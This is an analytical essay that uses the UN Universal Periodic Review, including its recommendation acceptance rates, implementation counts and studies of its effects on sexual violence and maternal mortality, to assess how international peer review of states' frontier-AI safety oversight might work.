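# What peer review of state human rights records suggests for international AI safety oversight

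## How states review one another, and what would count as compliance

In peer review among states, governments examine and comment on each other's conduct against agreed standards. Governments use it for economic policy, corruption, money laundering and nuclear safety. Since 2008, UN members have also used it for human rights through the Universal Periodic Review (UPR), which the UN Human Rights Council runs. Other states review each UN member state's record about every four and a half to five years and recommend improvements.

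The same procedure could in principle cover artificial intelligence. Every few years, a government would submit a report on how it oversees frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Officials from other countries would read the report and question a delegation about it. They might ask, for example, why a company released a certain model without outside testing. Then they would make recommendations. The state would announce which ones it accepts, and at its next review it would have to explain what it had done about them. No court would enforce the recommendations, and nobody could fine a state that did nothing. The human rights reviews offer long experience for judging whether governments would behave differently under such a system.

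*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) sketched something similar, an organisation that would help governments adopt AI regulation and monitor whether they had done so, much as existing bodies do for money laundering, civil aviation and shipping. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (December 2026) urges Britain to use its G20 presidency to seek global guardrails against losing control of AI, and says this requires the support of the United States and China. Companies in those two countries build most of the strongest models, so a review that both countries ignored would largely fail to serve its purpose.

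### What a government would report on

A state's AI safety practices are what its government does to control dangerous AI. They include its laws, the institutes that test models for it, the channels through which it learns of accidents, its supervision of developers, and its own use of AI in the armed forces and civil service.

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes two American state laws for comparison. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers (companies that train the most advanced AI models) to publish and follow a safety framework, which explains how they test their models for dangerous capabilities and what they will do if they find them. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, adds a duty to report safety incidents within 72 hours. A US delegation questioned about these laws by other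 countries would be answering for rules that the federal government neither wrote nor enforces.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, gives an idea of how long a full list could get. It uses public information to rate 24 countries on 22 indicators, from legislation to the tracing of what AI agents do. About two-thirds of the countries had fairly stable arrangements for setting standards, and more than half had them for laws and ethical rules. Fewer than 40% had them for red teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and related audits, and fewer than 30% had them for reporting incidents and near misses. The report leaves out military uses, so a peer review that copied its list would omit the one area where the government, rather than a company, decides how to use the system.

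Reviewers can also learn less than they might expect from the fact that a state has a law or an institute. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) examined the rules of twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the European Union. Only 22% of the relevant provisions were in binding law, and almost every body that evaluates models lacked the power to act on its findings.

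AI differs from human rights in who does the harm. A police officer who beats a prisoner works for the state, and Carraro (2019), in *Promoting Compliance with Human Rights*, notes that in several cases the executive itself was the main violator. States do not, as a rule, train frontier models. Companies do, and a government's conduct consists largely of what it demands of them and whether it checks. A recommendation from abroad would first have to move a government, which would then have to move a company. (The developers do report on themselves already: *Inside AI risk management*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, analyses what they submit under the Hiroshima reporting framework.)

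The fight against bribery may be a closer precedent than human rights. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries, has a Working Group on Bribery whose members have reviewed one another since 1999. As Jongen explains in *Peer review and compliance with international anti-corruption norms* (2021), the group examines both the text of each country's law and whether its authorities investigate and prosecute companies that pay bribes abroad. A review of AI safety would similarly have to judge governments by how they police firms.

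Most countries have no frontier developer to regulate. Schwab and colleagues write that each of them has to govern "models built elsewhere, by companies it cannot license or tax". Reviewers could not sensibly ask such a country to halt a training run, but they could ask which AI systems its ministries buy, what it forbids people to do with AI, and whether its hospitals or banks have to report failures.

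### Peers, independent experts and inspectors

Pagani's OECD study *Peer Review* defines the practice as the systematic examination and assessment of a state's performance by other states. Its ultimate goal is to help the state under review improve its policy making, adopt best practices and comply with established standards. The reviewers may be specialists. Jongen reports that about half the delegates to the bribery group come from justice ministries, prosecution services or attorney generals' departments. They are peers because each represents a government. In the UPR, every recommendation carries the name of the state that made it, so a minister who rejects one is turning down a particular foreign government.

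In expert review, the reviewers do not speak for a state. The UN treaty bodies, for example, are committees of independent experts that each monitor one human rights treaty. A state's delegation meets the committee for two or three sessions of three hours each. Members point out gaps in the state's report and earlier recommendations that had no effect, and the committee then publishes its collective conclusions. Creamer and Simmons (2020) describe this procedure in *The Proof is in the Process* and add that most commentators consider the recommendations not legally binding. The reviewers' independence is limited here too, since by 2000 almost half of the elected members had been government employees.

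Peers and expert committees both start from what the state chooses to tell them. The UN secretariat supplements the state's report with material from other sources, but neither kind of reviewer can demand entry to a building. Inspectors can visit sites and examine records or equipment, which allows verification, meaning that they can check a claim with evidence the claimant does not control. Several proposals for AI would create similar powers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) considers a treaty whose verification body could inspect in every signatory state, possibly on the model of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty or the Chemical Weapons Convention. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) goes further. Its proposed treaty would require audits of any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power, and the audits would also cover the developer's information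 security and governance. A network of government AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it judged the risk unacceptable.

Suppose a government reports that the country's AI developers test every new model for the ability to help make biological weapons. In a peer review, an official from another state can ask who ran the tests and recommend that someone outside the company repeat them. An independent committee can compare the government's claim with the published results and say if the results don't support it. An inspector can ask for the test logs and rerun the tests.

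### Five outcomes, from taking part to real compliance

People who call a review a success can mean quite different things by it. It helps to arrange the possible outcomes as a ladder, from the easiest to the hardest:

1. Participation: the state sends a report and a delegation.
2. Acceptance: it agrees to carry out a recommendation. (In the UPR a state "notes" the recommendations it does not accept.)
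3. Implementation: it takes steps to carry the recommendation out, for example by passing a law.
4. Compliance: its conduct comes to match the standard, so that officials apply the law and companies feel it.
5. Real compliance: the change would not have happened, or not so soon or so fully, without the review.

Jongen similarly distinguishes adopting rules from following them, and adds effectiveness, which means that the underlying problem shrinks. A country can outlaw bribery and prosecute it while companies go on paying bribes. Effectiveness is not on this ladder because it depends on whether the standard was any good. A government might comply faithfully with an AI testing standard that misses the dangerous capability.

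States do not always receive a recommendation, accept it and then carry it out, in that order. A government may publicly refuse a recommendation to protect its pride or please its voters, then quietly carry it out a year later. Another may pass a law shortly before its review to have something to show. That law would be an effect of the review even though no state had recommended it.

A state can take part in a review, accept a recommendation, implement it and comply with it without the review having achieved anything. Norvia, an invented country, is home to one frontier developer. It sends a minister to its review with a long report, receives 60 recommendations and accepts 52, including a neighbour's advice to make developers report serious incidents to a public authority. Eighteen months later, parliament passes the law. The authority opens, the developer files its reports, and officials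 follow them up. But the ministry had drafted the bill a year before the review, after an AI system failed in a hospital, and already had the votes to pass it. Its diplomats had even suggested the wording to the neighbour, knowing that Norvia would soon be able to claim the credit. The law would have passed in the same month without the review.

Jongen warns against treating every implemented recommendation as a success of peer review, as a simple count would do with Norvia's. A state may adopt a recommended policy that it had already planned, and several monitoring bodies often examine the same country at once. To find out whether Norvia had planned its change anyway, an evaluator would need to know when the bill was first drafted and who was pushing for it, or to compare Norvia with similar countries that had not yet been reviewed.

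Here, "real compliance" means a change that the review helped bring about, for instance by closing a loophole in a bill or giving a wavering minister an argument. This test is fairer than asking whether the change would have happened without the review. Suppose a UN committee, a foreign government and a domestic campaign all call for the same law, and any two of them would have been enough to get it. The law would still pass if any one of them were absent, so under the stricter test none of them would get credit. Carraro's interviewees described change in human rights as coming from many such demands piling up, and Creamer and Simmons reject any account that rests on a single cause.

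Because causes are so hard to separate, Carraro asked diplomats and committee members what they thought the reviews achieved. This approach makes sense because a review can work well and still fail to change a government's behavior, for reasons unrelated to the review. Participants also know the procedure from the inside. But they have invested time in it, which may bias their answers, and Carraro does not claim that their perceptions match actual levels of compliance. Their answers are better evidence of how reviews work than of how much reviews change what governments do.

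### Four ways a review could change conduct

Scholars disagree about why states keep promises that nobody can enforce. The enforcement school holds that governments comply when breaking a promise would leave them worse off than keeping it. The management school holds that most governments mean to comply but fall short because the rules are unclear or they lack money and staff. Constructivists argue that governments comply when they have come to see a rule as legitimate and the conduct it requires as right. Carraro and Jongen both treat these explanations as compatible, and between them they suggest four ways a review can change a state's conduct.

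Reviews put governments under pressure from other governments. Delegations dislike explaining to the same colleagues, one review after another, why nothing has happened, and a recommendation accepted from an ally becomes a sort of promise to that ally. Reviews can also reassure governments that others are acting. In the bribery case, Jongen writes, companies from countries that don't prosecute have an advantage over companies from countries that do, so each government has a reason to hold back unless it can see that the others are acting. A government that fears losing AI developers to laxer countries is in a similar position. But on the enforcement school's reasoning, the more a state stands to gain by breaking its commitments, the heavier the penalty has to be, and embarrassment at a review is a small penalty compared with the prospect of leading the world in AI. Comley (2019) writes in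 *Peer review in the context of regional integration*, a paper about economic policy, that peer pressure rarely works unless a country can be persuaded that the policy serves its own interest.

A government may also learn from being reviewed. To write its report, a ministry has to find out what its own regulators are doing, which it may not have known. Its officials hear how other countries dealt with the same problem and meet people they can contact later. Creamer and Simmons distinguish this growth in knowledge and capacity from what they call elite socialization, in which officials who keep meeting their counterparts gradually change their view of what a respectable government does. In AI, though, there are limits to what a government can learn this way. The World Internet Conference group links uneven progress in safety research and red teaming to their dependence on specialist teams,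 accumulated tools and steady investment, and a government cannot acquire those just by talking to its peers.

The findings can matter at home even if no foreign government follows them up. Once a review is public, a newspaper can quote it, an opposition party can raise it in parliament, and a campaign group can cite it to support its complaint. Campaign groups can also contribute to the review, as they do in the treaty body system by submitting "shadow reports" that contradict or complete the official one. Creamer and Simmons write that "what is discussed in Geneva does not stay in Geneva". The pressure then comes from voters and courts, which a government finds harder to ignore than a diplomat. This assumes that people may criticise the government and that enough of them care how the state supervises AI companies.

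Finally, a bad review can lead others to withhold money or access. A donor may cut aid, a trading partner may let a deal lapse, or investors may go elsewhere. These decisions are made by others acting on the reviewers' judgement. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* raises the possibility that future rules will limit access to powerful AI in countries that govern it badly. If the exporters of chips or models tied sales to a good review, a country that ignored recommendations could lose its supply. That threat would matter to countries that have to buy these products, but hardly at all to those that sell them.

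It could also punish states for failures they did not intend, which management scholars argue is useless at best and may make matters worse. A government that employs nobody able to test a model needs trained people and a budget for them, which it would not get by losing access to advanced chips.

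## The Universal Periodic Review: which recommendations states accept and carry out

Critics accused the UN's old Commission on Human Rights of choosing its targets for political reasons and failing to respond to serious abuses. By 2005 Kofi Annan, then Secretary-General, thought its "credibility deficit" was harming the reputation of the whole UN. He proposed replacing the Commission with a Human Rights Council that would act as a "chamber of peer review" and examine every state on all its obligations (Lane 2026, *The Universal Periodic Review and the UK*). The General Assembly created the Council in 2006 and told it to treat all states equally. A year later the Council adopted the procedure for the Universal Periodic Review, and the first reviews took place in April 2008.

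States have joined different treaties, so negotiators had to decide which standards to hold them to. According to Shah and Sivakumaran's *The Use of International Human Rights Law in the Universal Periodic Review*, they compromised on the UN Charter, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the human rights treaties that the state has joined and the pledges it has made. Reviewers also take the laws of war into account. Liechtenstein argued for including the Declaration because it covers the full range of rights, however few treaties a state has joined. Shah and Sivakumaran found that governments went beyond this list in the 57,685 recommendations of the first two cycles, also drawing on refugee law, labour law and international criminal law. AI safety has no text with the standing of the Universal Declaration, so governments would have to agree on one or let each reviewer bring its own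 standards.

### One cycle, from the first report to the next review

Each cycle starts with three documents. The government writes a national report, which it should prepare in broad consultation with campaign groups and others at home. The UN human rights office compiles what treaty bodies and other UN experts have found about the country. In a third document, it summarises submissions from campaign groups and from the national human rights institution, a public body that monitors rights at home. Reviewers can compare the government's account with the other two documents.

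A delegation then goes to Geneva for a three-and-a-half-hour session where any UN member may speak. The delegation has 70 minutes for its opening statement, replies and closing remarks, which leaves 140 minutes for everyone else. Gianni Magazzeni, who headed the UN's UPR office from 2017 to 2023, writes in the foreword to Lane's book that about 105 states make recommendations at an average review. That gives them about 80 seconds each, too little to question a minister closely. In the early years, some delegations used most of their time on the opening statement, or answered questions in batches and left out the awkward ones.

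Three states, known as the troika, support the session, and a report then lists every recommendation. The government under review has a few months to consult at home and decide which recommendations to accept and which to note, though accepting one creates no legal duty.

The full Human Rights Council then adopts the outcome. UPR Info is a Geneva organisation that promotes the review and helps campaign groups use it. Its *Strengthening the Universal Periodic Review* (2026) warns that adoption could become "a procedural formality", because governments repeat what they said at the review and other states congratulate them. UPR Info wants governments to present a plan with priorities and dates at this step, and wants the states that made recommendations to offer money or expertise.

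Halfway through the cycle, a government may publish a mid-term report on its progress, but most do not. Lane counts 89 states that submitted a mid-term report in at least one of the first three cycles, and 26 that did so in all three. No UN body formally follows up between reviews. At the next review, the government has to say what it did about the recommendations it accepted, and other states make new ones.

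Nearly every government takes part. Israel boycotted its review in 2013 but came back later that year, and no other state refused to attend until the United States did in 2025.

### What reviewers ask for and what governments accept

By Lane's count, which treats identical recommendations from different countries as separate, the average state received 111 recommendations in the first cycle and 210 in the third. To compare what recommendations demand, Edward McMahon of the University of Vermont devised a scale of five "action categories", which UPR Info uses in its public database. A recommendation's category depends mainly on its verb. Category 1 asks a state to share information or seek help, category 2 to continue something, category 3 to consider a change, category 4 to take general action, and category 5 to take a specific step. In a review of AI safety, "continue to promote safe AI"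 would fall into category 2, "strengthen the oversight of AI developers" into category 4, and "require outside testing before a model's release" into category 5.

The table combines Lane's acceptance rates with results from UPR Info's *Beyond promises* (2014), which examined what 165 countries had done by the middle of their first cycle.

| Category | Example | Accepted, first cycle | Accepted, third cycle | Fully or partly carried out by mid-term, first cycle |
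|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Minimal action | Seek international assistance | 97% | 71% | 53% |
| 2. Continue | Continue the fight against torture | 95% | 96% | 64% |
| 3. Consider | Consider alternatives to detaining migrants | 60% | 51% | 47% |
| 4. General action | Take further steps on access to education | 82% | 87% | 52% |
| 5. Specific action | Commute all death sentences | 56% | 52% | 35% |

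Overall, states accepted 73% of recommendations in each of the first two cycles and 75% in the third. But in the third cycle they accepted 96% of those that asked them to continue what they were doing and only 52% of those that asked for a specific step. (Category 1 makes up about 1% of the total, so its fall means little.)

The rate for category 3 is low even though these recommendations only ask a state to consider something. McMahon and Marta Ascherio, whom Lane quotes, explain that reviewers often use "consider" for subjects on which they expect resistance, as when Western states ask African ones to decriminalise same-sex relations. A government that agrees even to consider such a change may later have to report what it decided.

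In the third cycle, 37% of recommendations were specific. States accepted 52% of these, so the average state, which received 210 recommendations, agreed to about 40 specific steps. These steps made up roughly a quarter of all accepted recommendations, and requests to continue existing policies made up another quarter. A government can therefore accept three-quarters of its recommendations and commit itself to rather few new measures.

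Requests that a state continue what it is already doing rose from 14% of recommendations in the first cycle to 20% in the third. Lane suggests that states may have acted on earlier advice and now need only carry on. Reviewers may also have become more polite, especially towards friends. The totals do not show which explanation is right, because a government that has done well and one with sympathetic reviewers receive the same sort of request. McMahon, in *The Universal Periodic Review*, a study of the first cycle, urged states to make fewer recommendations of this kind.

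Acceptance rates are also a poor guide to how seriously a government takes the review. A government may accept few recommendations because it promises only what it intends to do, or many because it expects no penalty for breaking its word. In the third cycle, African states accepted 80% of their recommendations and the Western group 70%. At its 2017 review, the United Kingdom accepted 96 of its 234 recommendations. *The United Kingdom's Third Universal Periodic Review, 2017*, a factsheet from the UPR Project at Birmingham City University, puts that at 41%, the lowest rate in the European Union. North Korea accepted none in the first cycle and more than a hundred in the second, which is more than the United Kingdom accepted in 2017. One of the diplomats and experts Carraro interviewed called the increase "huge progress".

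### Two counts of what governments carried out

For its 2014 study, UPR Info asked governments, campaign groups, national human rights institutions and UN agencies what had happened to each recommendation two and a half years after the review. They commented on 11,527 of the 20,452 recommendations. UPR Info judged from these comments that states had acted on 48% of those 11,527, fully implementing 18% and partly implementing 30%, and had done nothing about another 48%. The comments on the remaining 4% didn't give enough information to judge.

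UPR Info called a recommendation "partly implemented" if the state had taken some action on it, and it concedes that even a minimal step can count as progress on a vaguely worded recommendation. The 48% rate covers only recommendations that someone commented on. The rest may differ, since contributors sometimes stayed silent because they did not know of any action. The overall rate would be about 27% if governments had ignored all the uncommented recommendations and above 70% if they had acted on all of them, though both extremes are unlikely.

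In 2016, the Universal Rights Group, another non-governmental organisation, found a much higher figure. Its researchers, Subhas Gujadhur and Marc Limon, studied 74 countries. Lane reports that they found states had implemented 68% of their first-cycle recommendations, 48% fully and 20% partly.

The two studies differ in timing and sources. Gujadhur and Limon used the reports that governments wrote for their second reviews, about four years after the first. Governments had therefore had much longer to act than in UPR Info's study, and UPR Info had heard that some hurry to act as the next review approaches. The governments were also assessing their own performance, and Gujadhur and Limon remark that only a "brave government" would admit to the UN that it had failed to carry out its recommendations. UPR Info, by contrast, received more than 800 submissions from civil society and only 30 mid-term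 reports from governments. For the United States, it heard only from campaign groups, which tend to stress what a government has left undone.

Lane suspects that the choice of sources explains more of the gap than the extra time does. The figures for Latin America and the Caribbean support this. UPR Info found that states there had fully implemented 12% of their recommendations, and the Universal Rights Group found 53%. Governments across a whole region are unlikely to have made that much progress in about two years. But the studies also covered different sets of countries, so nobody can say exactly how much each difference contributed. Finding out would require governments and their critics to assess the same recommendations on the same date.

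Lane estimates that 58% of recommendations were fully or partly implemented, averaging the two studies because one leans towards the critics and the other towards the governments. This is a sensible guess, but it mixes results from two different points in the cycle.

How good such a rate looks depends on what it is compared with. Nigeria accepted 90% of its first-cycle recommendations and fully or partly implemented 43%. The legal scholar Damian Etone saw a "significant compliance gap". Lane points out that Nigeria did about as well as the rest of the world. Both are right, since Nigeria and most other states fell well short of their promises.

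### Accepted and refused recommendations

By mid-term, states had acted on 55% of the recommendations they had accepted and on 19% of those they had only noted. They had also acted on 66% of the voluntary pledges they made at the review.

Governments may carry out the recommendations they accept for reasons other than having publicly promised to. They choose what to accept, and they are likely to choose what they already intend to do or can do easily. For example, they accept nearly every request to continue an existing policy, and these requests also have the highest implementation rate. The figure for voluntary pledges fits this explanation too, since governments write those themselves. Acceptance may still add some pressure. To measure that pressure, researchers would have to compare accepted and noted recommendations that were equally demanding and equally welcome to the government, which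 UPR Info did not do.

States sometimes change course after refusing a recommendation. In 2009 Canada declined Denmark's recommendation to reconsider its position on the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, but it endorsed the declaration in November 2010. China refused several recommendations on the death penalty in 2009, then abolished it for 13 economic crimes in 2011, which left 55 capital crimes. Denmark announced halfway through its cycle that it accepted 20 recommendations it had earlier noted. UPR Info counts the Canadian and Chinese decisions as success stories but gives no evidence that the review influenced either.

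Whether states act on a recommendation also depends on its subject. States had acted on 78% of the recommendations about HIV and AIDS and about two-thirds of those about human trafficking and disability. They had failed to act on 90% of those about freedom of movement, 77% of those about the death penalty and 70% of those about press freedom. UPR Info notes that specialised UN agencies help governments with many of the subjects on which they acted most often, whereas many of the recommendations they acted on least often would loosen a government's control over its people. If AI followed the same pattern, governments would be more willing to accept help in training people to test models than to give up a military use of AI.

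### What the counts leave open

Lane knows of no study that repeats either count across many countries for the second or third cycle, so the best figures describe promises that governments made between 2008 and 2011. Lane expects the rate to have fallen since, because the number of recommendations has nearly doubled, whereas UPR Info expected in 2014 that it would rise as campaign groups learned to use the review. With so few mid-term reports and no official follow-up, a researcher would have to check tens of thousands of recommendations to find out who was right.

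Counting recommendations also gives extra weight to popular subjects. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Annex 2*, a progress table for Australia's first review, opens with recommendations from six countries that all concern joining the same agreement, an addition to the UN torture convention that provides for independent visits to places of detention. Australia had accepted all six recommendations and implemented none. One unratified treaty therefore appears as six failures, and ratifying it would have turned most of them into successes.

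The largest gap in the evidence is whether recommendations cause the action that follows them. UPR Info writes that recommendations "triggered" action, but its method shows only that the action came afterwards. In its first success story, Sierra Leone received a recommendation in May 2011 to ratify two conventions on child labour and ratified them the next month. Governments rarely propose and ratify a treaty that quickly, so the work had probably begun before the review. The review may have sped up ratification, or the reviewers may have recommended something they knew was coming.

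UPR Info's *The Butterfly Effect* (2016) credits the review with further reforms, such as Fiji's removal of the death penalty from its military code. Lane objects that the organisation presented its ten case studies as direct results of the review without proving the connection. The two counts provide evidence only up to implementation, the third rung on the ladder of outcomes. They cannot establish real compliance and do not measure whether people's lives improved.

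### How participants rate the review

Carraro used a survey and 40 interviews to compare the UPR with the UN treaty bodies. The respondents on the UPR were diplomats, while those on the treaty bodies included both diplomats and committee members.

Most respondents thought the UPR put strong pressure on states, both from other governments and from the public. Most thought the treaty bodies created public pressure only to some extent or not at all. Interviewees attributed the UPR's pressure partly to each recommendation being listed with the name of the country that made it, and to states having to report back at the next review. They also thought campaign groups could follow the UPR more easily, because the record shows which recommendations a state has accepted.

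A large majority said that the treaty bodies gave an accurate picture of a country, while opinion on the UPR was evenly split. One interviewee proposed removing the country names from the UPR reports on Finland and China and asking someone which country respects human rights more. The interviewee expected the reader to answer wrongly from the UPR reports but correctly from the treaty bodies' conclusions. Interviewees blamed the UPR's inaccuracies on political motives and reviewers' ignorance of the countries concerned.

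The treaty bodies also scored somewhat higher on learning. No interviewee named learning as a success of the UPR, although over 40% of survey respondents thought the UPR taught states a good deal.

The treaty bodies again scored higher than the UPR on whether their recommendations were practical, but part of their lead may come from committee members judging their own work. About 77% of the members thought their recommendations were largely or completely feasible, compared with 53% of the diplomats who had to respond to them. The diplomats' figure is close to the UPR's score. Interviewees described UPR recommendations as vague but realistic, and treaty body recommendations as precise but too ambitious. The finding on pressure is harder to attribute to this kind of bias, since committee members had no obvious reason to underrate their own influence.

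Carraro concludes that the treaty bodies work best for governments that want to improve and need advice, while the UPR works better on governments that need a push. The two could support each other if UPR reviewers made more use of the treaty body experts' findings. An AI review could copy this arrangement, with independent specialists identifying the problems and governments pressing for the remedies. However, the evidence for this arrangement comes from participants' opinions rather than measured compliance.

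### Is the review an empty ritual?

Hilary Charlesworth and Emma Larking subtitled their book about the UPR *Rituals and Ritualism*, where ritualism means going through a procedure correctly while losing sight of its purpose. Much of the evidence fits that description, including the 80-second speeches, the congratulations when the Council adopts an outcome, and the requests to continue existing policies. UPR Info itself complains that governments too often rush to tick boxes before their next review instead of dealing with the causes of a problem.

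Lane finds that Britain, for example, has made limited progress on the recommendations and likens its record to ritualism. Britain nevertheless does much of the review process correctly. Its delegations have always included the minister responsible for human rights at home. It has submitted mid-term reports in all three completed cycles, and it has admitted failings in its national reports, such as widespread misunderstanding of the Human Rights Act in the public sector.

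The anthropologist Jane Cowan, who contributed to Charlesworth and Larking's book, treats the review as a public ritual of audit, but a ritual can still have a purpose. Shah and Sivakumaran report that Walter Kälin argues in the same book that a state affirms a human right each time it invokes that right in a recommendation. A government that tells another to stop torturing prisoners has publicly agreed that torture is wrong, and its critics at home can quote the recommendation.

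Lane mainly answers the charge by arguing that people within a country can use the review whatever their government intends. British politicians have cited the numbers of accepted and noted recommendations in parliamentary debates and when questioning ministers. Since the second cycle, the government has also sent its national report to Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, though only after submitting it to the UN, so the committee can criticise the report but not help write it. Parliaments elsewhere are rarely more involved, and only 32 states included members of parliament in their delegations in the third cycle.

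OpenGlobalRights' *Taking stock* describes a coalition of Irish groups that campaigned around the review, and a partnership in Mongolia between the government and civil society. UPR Info found that Mongolia had acted on 55% of its recommendations by mid-term, compared with 33% for Asia as a whole. The partnership may have helped, but a government willing to work with its critics might have acted on many of the recommendations anyway.

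In UPR Info's *Beyond the Procedure* (2017), an official of the UN human rights office calls the review "senseless" unless people in the country concerned are involved. But freedom of the press, freedom of association and the protection of human rights defenders are among the ten subjects on which states most often failed to act. Critics whose government silences them therefore cannot use the review, and they cannot count on it to win them the freedom to do so.

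## Did the Universal Periodic Review change conditions on the ground?

The counts of implemented recommendations measure official steps, such as passing a law against torture, but not whether the police stop beating prisoners. Few researchers have measured the conduct itself and tried to work out what would have happened without the review.

*State human rights performance and recommendations under the universal periodic review* (2019) found that states with worse records receive more recommendations. This is to the reviewers' credit, but it makes a simple comparison between states a misleading test of the review's effect, because the states that receive the most recommendations will also be the ones with the most abuse.

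### Sexual violence by government forces

*Conflict-related sexual violence and the Universal Periodic Review* (Dietrich, Hug and Pauselli, 2025) examines whether government forces commit less sexual violence in armed conflicts after other states raise the subject at a review. A 2008 Security Council resolution already obliged governments to protect women from such violence. Most governments therefore needed only to make their forces obey existing rules, not pass new laws, so the study tests whether reviews change conduct.

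The study covers the first three cycles. It measures violence with annual scores from 0 to 3, which other researchers had drawn separately from the reports of Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the US State Department. It uses two lists of recommendations. One, by the researcher Karin Johansson, covers only sexual violence, while a much broader one from the Sexual Rights Initiative also includes other violence against women.

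Dietrich and colleagues analysed these data in two ways. A fixed-effects model compared each country with itself over time, which removes lasting differences between countries. It also controlled for deaths in the conflict, sexual violence by rebels, the country's general human rights record and a few other factors. A matching method compared countries that had just received a recommendation with countries that had a similar history of recommendations but had not just received one. The table shows whether violence by government forces was higher or lower than expected.

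| Source of the scores | Same country over time, narrow list | Same country over time, broad list | Matched countries, narrow list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amnesty International | Higher at first, lower two years after the review | Slightly lower in the review year, higher the next year, slightly lower the year after | Higher, except in the fourth year after the review |
| Human Rights Watch | Lower in the review year, higher in the next two | Lower in the review year and the next, then higher | At most slightly lower |
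| US State Department | Lower in all three years | Lower only two years after the review | Higher in the review year and all four years after |

The results depend heavily on the data source and the method. With State Department scores and the narrow list, the review seems to reduce violence when each country is compared with itself over time, but to increase it when countries are compared with one another. Dietrich and colleagues conclude that recommendations reduced violence only in very limited contexts, and advise taking even that finding with "a large grain of salt".

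The higher scores are weak evidence that criticism made soldiers more violent. The scores depend on what outside organisations report, and a review may lead those organisations to examine a country more closely. Some countries also came up for review while their wars were getting worse.

A larger problem is that the study has almost no comparison group. Researchers would need to compare armies whose governments were challenged about sexual violence with armies whose governments were not. But Johansson found that for every government with a documented record of widespread sexual violence, at least one foreign government had raised the matter. Dietrich and colleagues found no exception in newer data. On the broad list, every state received a recommendation in every cycle, apart from Israel in 2008.

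The remaining comparisons are poor. Countries whose forces commit no sexual violence already score zero, so their scores cannot fall. An offending country can be compared with itself in other years, but wars escalate and die down for reasons unrelated to the review. The sample is also small. Up to 2021, only 24 reviews, in 18 countries, took place in a year when the data record sexual violence by government forces, so a ceasefire in two or three of those countries could change the result. A universal review of AI safety would create a similar difficulty, since every country with a frontier developer would presumably face questions about it.

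### Maternal deaths

*Universal Periodic Review recommendations and trajectories of maternal health*, a preprint from June 2026, follows 89 countries from 2005 to 2023. Each had at least 70 maternal deaths per 100,000 live births at the start. Over three review cycles, these countries received 41,733 recommendations, of which 405 concerned maternal health.

After the researchers adjusted for income per head and a history of state fragility, each additional recommendation on maternal health was associated with a 0.24% faster annual fall in maternal mortality (uncertainty range 0.08% to 0.40%). The odds that a skilled health worker attended a birth also rose 0.52% faster a year, and the odds that a woman used contraception rose 0.21% faster. Recommendations on women's health and on health systems were also associated with faster improvement in all three outcomes. Recommendations on abortion,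 family planning, sexual health and sex education were not associated with any of them.

The researchers warn that their design, which compares whole countries, rules out causal inference. The size of the link is one reason to heed the warning. According to UNICEF's *Trends in maternal mortality 2000 to 2023*, the world's maternal mortality fell by 40% over that period, or about 2.2% a year. If every recommendation added 0.24 percentage points to the annual decline, nine or ten more would double its pace. That would be a surprisingly large effect for recommendations alone.

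The family planning result is also hard to explain if the recommendations caused the improvement. In that case, recommendations on family planning should have raised contraceptive use at least as much as recommendations on maternal health, but only the maternal health recommendations were associated with faster growth in contraceptive use.

A simpler explanation is that reviewers sent recommendations on maternal health mainly to countries where more mothers died and fewer gave birth with skilled help. Those countries had the most room to improve, and donors had the most reason to help them. Recommendations on abortion, family planning and sex education tended to go to countries with fewer maternal deaths.

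In a preliminary analysis, the *Health & Rights Observatory* from the Global Center for Health Diplomacy and Inclusion (CeHDI) compares countries that accepted 90% of their recommendations on maternal health with countries that accepted 50%. Among countries that had received 15 such recommendations, mortality fell faster in those that accepted more, but the difference was minimal among countries that had received five. CeHDI, too, says that its analysis cannot establish causality. Here too, governments may have accepted recommendations to do what they were already doing.

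### How an existing trend can look like an effect

The maternal health study starts in 2005, three years before the first review, and many countries were already improving by then. For example, a hypothetical country has been training midwives for years, and its maternal deaths fall by 20 per 100,000 births every year, from 400 in 2006. At its review in 2010, other states urge it to reduce maternal deaths. If deaths keep falling at the same rate, the decline is not evidence that the review helped.

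The average is 370 for the four years before the review (2006 to 2009) and 270 for the four years after it (2011 to 2014). A researcher who compared the two averages would credit the review with a reduction of 100, although the midwives would have achieved all of it without the review.

Comparing the country with a second one may not help. Suppose the second has 80 maternal deaths per 100,000 births, the figure falls by one a year, and reviewers sensibly ask it about something else. The country that received advice on maternal deaths will have improved faster, even in percentage terms, although the advice had no effect.

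Checking whether the decline sped up after 2010 would be better, but a donor might have started paying for new clinics in the same year. The check could also miss a real benefit. According to the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation's *Global maternal deaths fell to 240,000 in 2023* (2026), global progress was slower between 2015 and 2023 than between 2000 and 2015. A review that did some good in those later years could look useless because mortality would still be falling more slowly than before.

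### What the lottery for review dates makes possible

Researchers can avoid these problems by using the order in which states undergo review. On 21 September 2007 the Human Rights Council drew lots to set the order for the first cycle, with a fixed number of places for each region in every session. It kept the same order for the following cycles. For most countries, the review date therefore did not depend on how they were treating their people or whether conditions were improving.

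This lets researchers compare countries that drew early dates with similar countries that were still waiting. In the next example, both groups begin with 360 maternal deaths per 100,000 births. In each group, the figure would fall by 20 a year without a review and by 25 a year with one.

| Year | Countries reviewed in 2008 | Countries waiting until 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 360 | 360 |
| 2009 | 335 | 340 |
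| 2010 | 310 | 320 |

A researcher who looked only at the first group would see a fall of 50. The waiting group shows that 40 of that would have happened without the review, so the review accounts for the other 10.

This test would still miss small effects. The 89 countries in the maternal health study received about one and a half recommendations on the subject per review. Even if each recommendation sped up the decline in mortality by 0.24% a year, mortality in the early group would be only about 1% lower after three years, a difference researchers could hardly tell from chance.

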